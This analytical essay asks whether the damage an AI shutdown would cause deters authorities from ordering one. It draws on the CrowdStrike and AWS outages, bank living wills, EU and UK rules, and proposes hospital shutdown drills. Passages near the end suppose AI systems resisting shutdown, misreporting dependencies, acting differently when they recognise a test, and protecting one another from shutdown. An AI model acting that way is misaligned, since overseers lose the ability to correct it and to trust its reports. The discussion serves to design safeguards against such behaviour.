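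The best measurements of damage come from accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

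Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Its rivals recovered sooner. Delta's system for matching crews with flights could not catch up after the restart, a weakness that became obvious only on the day. Hospitals were also badly affected. A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* by researchers at the University of California San Diego found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could measure.

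Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed despite the damage. A few months later the company reported a gross retention rate of 97%, meaning it had lost only about 3% of its subscription income from existing customers. They may have trusted it to prevent a repeat, or found it too expensive to leave.

The second accident, on 20 October 2025, began in northern Virginia, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power from one of its main groups of data centres. A fault in AWS's system for managing internet addresses made a database service unreachable. Amazon repaired the fault in about three hours, but the problems it set off lasted for about 15. Most of the people affected had probably never thought of themselves as Amazon's customers. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, British banks and the UK tax authority all had trouble, and some owners of internet-connected mattresses could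 not control the temperature of their beds.

CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, estimated that the Amazon outage caused between $38 million and $581 million in insured losses. The upper figure is about 15 times the lower one, even though the outage was over and its cause was known. An authority estimating the cost of a future AI shutdown would have much less information. British MPs asked why regulators had not yet placed Amazon under the rules for critical suppliers.

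### Why an outage is a poor guide to a shutdown

These accidents came without warning, whereas an authority can usually give notice of a shutdown. They were also short, so most customers waited for the service to return instead of looking for another. Waiting would not be an option in a permanent shutdown. For both reasons, the cost of a shutdown can't be estimated by multiplying the cost of a one-day outage by the number of days the shutdown lasts.

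Suppose an AI service stops and its customers lose 10 units on the first day. If it comes back the next morning, the total loss is 10. If it never comes back and customers take 30 days to replace it, they lose an average of 5 a day, or 150 in all. With six months' notice, they might spend 20 on replacing it and lose nothing else. Multiplying the first day's loss by 365 would give 3,650, far more than customers lose in this example from a permanent shutdown, with or without notice.

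The estimate could also be too low if rival providers lack the capacity to take on all the customers at once, or if customers permanently lose data. CrowdStrike's fault was also different because it disabled customers' own computers. A hospital whose AI model stops can still use its computers for other work.

Neither accident can show whether fear of the damage deters an authority, because no authority had to decide whether to cause it.

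### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

A court may soon face such a decision. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the pending suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

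The plaintiffs want an injunction, a court order that makes someone do something or stop doing it. Lin set out the test that federal courts use for a permanent one. The party asking for it must show that:

1. it has suffered an irreparable injury;
2. money would not be an adequate remedy;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an injunction;
4. the injunction would not harm the public interest.

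A hospital that uses an AI model is not a party to the case, so harm to its patients would count mainly under the public interest. The last two parts of the test resemble the rule that an authority stops an institution only if H > C. But here the side that wants the order has to prove its case, so doubt about H favours the AI companies. A California state court would apply its own rules, but for a temporary injunction it would also compare the harm from granting the order with the harm from refusing it.

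In related cases, courts have sometimes left an unlawful government decision in force because cancelling it would harm people who depended on it. Judge Lin cited a 2012 case in which an appeals court did this because cancellation would have been "economically disastrous" and might have caused regional blackouts. She refused to leave Hegseth's designation in force because the government had been under her temporary order for five months and had not shown that the order did any harm. Under this approach, a company that warned of terrible consequences from a shutdown would need evidence, and a trial period could support or refute the warning.

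The appeals court in Washington was less demanding when it refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtained vital AI during a war. Courts may therefore give much more weight to the needs of an important user than to a provider's own losses. An AI company that wanted to resist a shutdown would have a stronger argument if it cited the harm to users such as hospitals.

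The nonprofits' suit will be only a partial test of this. It asks the court to stop the development of new models, so hospitals and businesses could presumably keep the ones they already use. The immediate losses would fall mainly on the AI companies, their investors and their suppliers. The court would have to weigh much more harm to users if it were asked to withdraw a model that millions already rely on.

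The table compares the cases on both questions.

| Case | How bad was the damage? | Did fear of damage change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of Claude from the US government, 2026 | Lost time and rebuilt software; no published total | It did not prevent the order, but probably slowed it: the military took seven months |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Distress and disrupted work; no measured loss | OpenAI gave way to actual protests within about a day |
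| Retirement of GPT-4o, February 2026 | Renewed distress among the remaining users | No |
| Bankruptcy of Character.AI, 2026 | Little for most users, if the sale goes through | No sign of it; a buyer took over without a state rescue |
| CrowdStrike failure, July 2024 | $5.4 billion in direct losses at the largest US companies | No test: it was an accident |
| AWS outage, October 2025 | Estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million | No test: it was an accident |
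| Lawsuit against AI developers, November 2026 | None so far | Pending |

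## Whether shutdown plans can remove the deterrent

The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, and it began asking contractors how much they relied on the model only days before the ban. An authority that had prepared could have moved faster, and a provider that knew this would have less reason to expect the authority to hesitate. Large banks have had to prepare for their own closure since the 2008 financial crisis, so their record gives some idea of what planning can achieve.

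### How a plan makes a threat believable

Suppose a regulator threatens to shut down a dangerous AI model unless its provider repairs it. Left unrepaired, the model would do 10 units of harm. The provider would lose 5 units by repairing the model and 20 if it were shut down. If a shutdown would do 30 units of damage to the hospitals and firms that use the model, the regulator will not carry out the threat. The provider can work this out, so it does not repair the model.

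A *wind-down plan* is a prepared procedure for closing an institution or service while its vital functions continue. If such a plan cuts the damage from a shutdown from 30 to 6, the regulator would rather shut the model down than leave it unrepaired. The provider expects this and pays for the repair. The model stays on and nobody uses the plan, but preparing it is still worthwhile if it costs less than 5, the harm avoided minus the cost of the repair.

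Governments can also try to make their threat to let a bank fail believable by limiting their own power to rescue it. American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail* contrasts this with policies that make a bailout unnecessary, such as procedures that let a bank fail without much disruption. A law that only forbids rescues does not reduce the damage from a collapse, so officials have the same reason as before to look for an exception. A plan for handling the failure limits the damage, so officials have less reason to go back on their threat and the time inconsistency is less severe.

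A misaligned AI might not respond to the threat of shutdown as a company would, but a shutdown plan would still make people more willing to switch it off. But in Saklakov's model, a higher chance of shutdown makes a far-sighted AI system more willing to fight. A plan could therefore provoke a system that was able to resist, so it would be safer to have the plan ready before any system can resist.

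### How a bank's living will works

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large American banks to file wind-down plans, known as living wills, with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. Regulators call the orderly closure or restructuring of a failing bank *resolution*. According to the Federal Reserve's *Resolution plans*, the largest and most complex banks must file a plan every other year. The process works roughly as follows:

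1. The bank identifies its critical operations, such as processing payments, whose interruption could threaten the country's financial stability. The federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, require the two agencies to review banks' operations at least every six years and decide whether to add any.
2. It works out which subsidiaries, staff, computer systems and contracts each critical operation needs.
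3. It describes how those operations would continue if the bank failed. The largest American banks generally plan for the parent company to go bankrupt while its main subsidiaries stay open, using money set aside for them.
4. The agencies review the plan. If both find that it is not credible, they list its deficiencies, and the bank normally has 90 days to submit a revised plan. The eCFR requires the bank to explain any changes it will make to its business or structure.
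5. If the revised plan is still inadequate, the agencies can impose stricter requirements on the bank. If it has not fixed the plan after two more years, they can order it to sell parts of its business, under the conditions in the 2014 edition of the rules published by the GPO (2014).

Regulators have used some of these powers. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the largest American banks, and the Federal Reserve gave the banks until 1 October to fix the deficiencies. Wells Fargo's revision fell short, so in December the agencies barred it from setting up foreign banking units or buying businesses other than banks. They lifted the ban about four months later, after the bank improved its plan. Regulators have never ordered a bank to sell part of its business over a living will.

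By 2026 the regulators were much less critical. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. According to Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar*, regulators had criticized at least one of the eight in every earlier round. The banks had shown in exercises that they could speed up asset sales, delay less urgent payments and draw on backup funding, so their plans may have improved. But Kane would suspect that the regulators had lowered their standards, because he thought that powerful firms adapt to new rules and that officials have personal reasons to indulge them. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, abstained from the vote to release the feedback because he saw problems with the whole process, according to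 ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026).

The FDIC has a separate planning rule for insured banks, and its chairman, Travis Hill, wants to replace the banks' long narratives with quick access to the operational data regulators need during a failure (Sanneh, *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*, 2026). In June 2026 the FDIC proposed removing more than half of the required content and exempting 16 of the 48 banks that had to file (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements*, 2026). It also planned to test how quickly a bank could fill an online "data room" with the information potential buyers would need (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks*, 2026). Such a test could reveal more than a long document, because a bank can describe a capability it does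 not have.

### Why the pattern of links matters

A regulator that has a procedure for letting a bank fail may still not dare to use it if losses would spread widely. Bernard, Capponi and Stiglitz (2022), in *Bail-Ins and Bailouts*, worked out when a refusal to rescue is credible. In their model, the regulator proposes a *bail-in*, in which other banks that would suffer from the failure pay for the rescue. Each bank accepts or refuses. If any refuse, the regulator can cover their share, pay for a full rescue with public money, or let the losses spread. Banks will contribute only if they think the regulator would otherwise let the losses spread, and that threat is credible only if carrying it out would harm society less than a public rescue.

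An example shows why the answer depends on both the size of the loss and how the banks are linked. Bank A cannot repay some of its debts. Each of its creditors has 10 units of capital and fails if it loses more than that. Each failure destroys another 20 units of value but does not spread beyond A's creditors. A public rescue costs society half of A's shortfall, because raising the money through taxes does some damage. A owes everything to one bank in the sparse network and equal amounts to ten banks in the dense network.

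| A's shortfall | Cost to society of a rescue | Damage without a rescue, one creditor | Damage without a rescue, ten creditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20, so the regulator rescues A | 0, so it can refuse |
| 150 | 75 | 20, so it can refuse | 200, so the regulator rescues A |

When A is short by 20, ten creditors lose 2 each and all survive, while a single creditor loses 20 and fails. When A is short by 150, the ten creditors lose 15 each and all fail. The single creditor also fails, but the damage is no greater than it was at 20, and a rescue is much more expensive. A refusal to rescue is therefore more believable in the dense network after a small shock and in the sparse network after a large one.

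Sparse links also make it easier to collect contributions. If ten banks would share the benefit of a rescue, each may hope that the others will pay, but a single creditor cannot rely on anyone else. In 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the banks exposed to Long-Term Capital Management, a failing hedge fund. Fourteen of them put in about $3.6 billion, while Bear Stearns refused to contribute.

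Customers of an AI service can run out of reserves together, as banks can, although they do not pass on losses through debts. Suppose ten hospitals use the same model, and staff at each can do its work for up to ten days. A five-day suspension would do little harm, but a 15-day suspension would overwhelm all ten. A regulator could therefore credibly threaten only the shorter suspension. If preparation let each hospital manage for 16 days, the regulator could credibly threaten both.

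The model treats the links between banks as fixed, but Bernard and colleagues point out that a risky bank has reason to borrow from other risky banks. If it fails, those creditors are likely to be in trouble too and less able to absorb the loss, which makes a rescue more likely. An AI provider would gain similar protection if its customers' backup tools also ran on its AI model, because the backups would stop along with the main service.

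### What the banking reforms achieved

Sceptics worried that living wills would be irrelevant or that authorities would scrap them in a crisis, according to a VoxEU article by Bernard and his co-authors. The main test of this worry is the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021). The evaluation covered resolution plans, closer supervision and requirements for large banks to hold more capital and more debt that can absorb losses. Resolution was meant to give authorities an alternative to a public rescue or a disorderly collapse.

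Banks had become better able to bear losses. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), a draft of the same evaluation, compared the losses 58 important banks could absorb with those in 13 major bank failures in Japan and the crisis of 2008. A loss larger than those in about three quarters of the failures, including the cost of rebuilding the bank's capital, came to 15.3% of its risk-weighted assets. Of the 58 banks, 46 could have absorbed that much.

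The evidence on implicit guarantees was mixed. Large banks' borrowing advantage had shrunk since 2012 and tended to be smaller in countries that had carried out more resolution reforms. Investors also charged riskier banks more for debt that would absorb losses. But the advantage was still at least as large as before the 2008 crisis, which suggests that investors still expected some government help. This comparison does not show that the reforms failed, because some of the advantage may come from size or diversification, and lenders may have underestimated the risks before 2008.

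The Financial Stability Board estimated that the reforms were worth 0.30% of GDP and cost 0.09%, or about $216 billion against $65 billion across its members' economies. We can learn little about living wills in particular from these figures, because they rest mainly on the assumption that extra capital makes financial crises less likely. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis: Too-big-to-fail is still with us* (2021), the economist Martin Hellwig criticized the draft's treatment of capital as too narrow.

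Authorities also had few chances to use the new procedures. Between 2016 and the evaluation, they put three nationally important banks through resolution, but none of the global ones. Governments used public money to support a bank in at least eight cases over the same period, according to the draft. Most of this money went toward restructuring or closing banks after their shareholders had taken losses. The average global bank still had more than 1,000 subsidiaries in over 40 countries, which would make any plan hard to carry out in a weekend.

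### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Two failures in March 2023 tested the plans more directly. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, and more than nine tenths of its deposits were uninsured. It had filed its first plan with the FDIC three months earlier. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

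The FDIC first took its usual approach at Silicon Valley Bank, announcing that insured depositors would have their money by Monday morning and that uninsured depositors would receive an advance payment and a claim on the proceeds from selling the bank's assets. Two days later, with other banks losing deposits, the authorities promised to protect every depositor there and at Signature Bank in New York, which had also failed. They used the exception for serious economic damage in the 1991 law meant to make such rescues harder. They did not protect shareholders, and the FDIC charged other banks for the cost of covering uninsured depositors.

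Swiss authorities had prepared a detailed resolution plan for Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks. Instead of using it, on 19 March 2023 they arranged for rival UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion Swiss francs. They wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, guaranteed UBS against up to 9 billion francs of losses, and provided large emergency loans. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, later explained that carrying out the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. UBS gave up the guarantee that August without having used it.

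In a review published that October, the Financial Stability Board concluded that the authorities could have carried out the resolution plan for Credit Suisse. If so, they rejected a workable plan because they feared the consequences and had an alternative that seemed safer. Their preparation may still have helped, since a government with a usable plan can bargain better with a buyer. But both decisions show that a plan does not by itself convince officials that the remaining damage will be tolerable, especially when other banks are already in trouble.

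A sale like that of Credit Suisse would not make a dangerous AI model safe, so an authority would still need a workable plan for stopping the model.

### Does an official list protect the firms on it?

Planning usually requires authorities to decide which firms matter most, and publishing those firms' names could strengthen the belief that the state will rescue them. Investors reacted this way to the Comptroller's admission in 1984. An AI company on such a list could also cite the list in court as official evidence that the company's shutdown would harm the public.

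Firms do not always want to be designated systemically important. The insurer MetLife sued the US government in 2015 to escape its designation and won the following year. General Electric sold most of its finance business, and regulators then removed that business's designation. Both firms apparently thought that the extra rules cost more than any implicit guarantee was worth. The Financial Stability Board also found that systemically important banks had lost market share at home and become less profitable relative to other banks.

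The risk is therefore greatest when a list gives firms status without imposing demanding duties. An authority could reduce this risk by listing vital services instead of companies, as living wills do with critical operations, and by requiring a tested way to replace each service.

### What exists for AI and computing suppliers

European financial regulators have gone furthest in mapping dependence on technology. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for technology services. For services that support critical functions, the register also covers important subcontractors, how easily the firm could replace the supplier, and what would happen if the service stopped. A bank that bought access to an AI model would normally have to include that contract.

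European authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. No specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic was among them, although the cloud companies also sell AI models. The law is mainly meant to keep services running, but as a last resort national authorities can make financial firms stop using a critical supplier's service, temporarily or permanently. The authorities must give the firms time to adjust.

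In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the financial system. A designated supplier must map the subcontractors it relies on, test its response to severe disruption and prepare for its services to end, for example by arranging to return customers' data. Regulators can also bar it from serving financial firms. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had designated no suppliers, and a parliamentary committee was urging it to designate critical AI and cloud suppliers.

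The EU AI Act deals most directly with stopping AI. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. Authorities can order a dangerous system off the market or have it disabled. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and to fine developers that refuse. The high-risk rules were due to apply from the same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until August 2028.

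A stop button, however, does not give the people who rely on a system a replacement for it. Software that sorts emergency patients counts as high-risk under the Act, so a hospital should be able to halt it safely, but the hospital would still need another way to sort its patients. An agent that only booked routine appointments would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

A California bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely, and to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

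*Systemically Important Technology*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, proposes extending the banking approach to technology companies in general. A council of regulators would identify vital firms by their size, their links to others and how easily customers could replace them, then supervise them more closely. Size alone is not enough to identify these firms, as the article shows with Zoom, which had only about 4,400 employees when schools and offices came to depend on its video calls during the pandemic.

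| Rules or proposal | AI models | Indirect suppliers | Ordered shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU register and critical suppliers | Yes, when financial firms buy them as a service | Important subcontractors behind critical functions | Authorities can make financial firms stop using a critical supplier |
| UK critical third parties | Only if the Treasury designates the supplier | A designated supplier must map its own | Regulators can bar a supplier from serving financial firms |
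| EU AI Act | Yes | No map of who depends on a model | Yes, but no plan for users' needs |
| *Systemically Important Technology* | Could include them | Would count links between firms | Mainly concerned with failures |

The rules that require records of dependence cover finance, and the rules on stopping AI do not require anyone to record who would be harmed. A European authority that withdrew a model could check the registers to see which banks used it, but would have no equivalent record for hospitals.

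### A shutdown drill for one hospital

*Systemically Important Technology* also describes an informal test of dependence. In 2019 a technology reporter tried to avoid the biggest technology companies for six weeks and found it nearly impossible because so many other services relied on them. Companies run similar tests on their own systems. Netflix has long used a program that switches off its servers at random during working hours, so that its engineers have to build a service that keeps running when servers fail.

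A hospital could test its dependence on an AI model in a similar way. It would first list every task that uses the model, who would do each task if the model stopped, and which of its suppliers' products might run on the same model. Staff would then switch off these uses in stages, starting with the safest. A senior doctor could end the drill at any time, and emergency care would keep its normal tools until the backups had worked elsewhere.

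The table gives invented results, measured in hours of extra staff work.

| What the hospital switches off | First drill | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The appointment agent in one clinic, for two hours | 3 | 2 |
| Every AI service it buys directly, for one day | 60 | 25 |
| Those services and suppliers' products that use the same model, for three days | 540 | 150 |

The hospital lost 540 hours in the three-day shutdown, three times the 180 it might have expected from the one-day result. The laboratory's software and the backup tool for appointments turned out to use the same model through a reseller, and unfinished work piled up each day. The hospital then moved the backup to a different model, wrote down booking rules that only the agent had stored, and had staff practise making appointments by hand. When it repeated the three-day drill, it lost 150 hours.

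Suppose leaving the model on for those three days would do harm equivalent to 300 hours of work. An authority that considered only this hospital would not have ordered the shutdown before the repairs, because 540 hours is more than 300, but could have ordered it afterwards. The drill improved the authority's estimate of the collateral harm, and the repairs reduced that harm.

A good register might have revealed the reseller, but it could not have shown that staff had forgotten how to book appointments, that a documented backup took a day to start, or that some listed services hardly mattered. A drill can reveal these things because people have to do the work without the model.

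One hospital's drill also wouldn't show an authority whether the backup provider could handle 100 new customers at once, so hospitals in the same region would have to run some drills together. A three-day drill may miss problems that take a month to appear, such as missed follow-up appointments. The hospital would need to repeat the drill at least every year, because it will keep finding new uses for the model.

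### How a provider or an AI system could distort the results

A provider that wants to deter a shutdown benefits when the hospital struggles in a drill, but a hospital that struggles too much may look for a second supplier. If the provider knew the date in advance, it could make the drill look harder than a real shutdown by withholding help with moving data, or easier by lending extra staff. It might also tell regulators that customers could not manage without it while telling those customers that they could leave at any time. An authority could request the documents given to each group and compare them.

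A misaligned AI could interfere in less visible ways. If the hospital asked it to help list dependencies, it might leave some out or exaggerate others. It might also behave differently if it recognized the drill as a test, as some models seem to do in safety experiments. Even a backup model from another developer might not be neutral, since models in the peer-preservation studies sometimes protected one another from shutdown.

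The hospital can limit these problems by controlling the switch and the measurements itself. Its own staff should choose the date of the drill, tell the provider as little as safety allows, and record delays and errors in a system that neither the provider nor the model can change. They can compare wards in the drill with similar wards that keep the model on. They can also compare drills with accidental outages of the same length, and should investigate if the hospital copes much better in a real outage.
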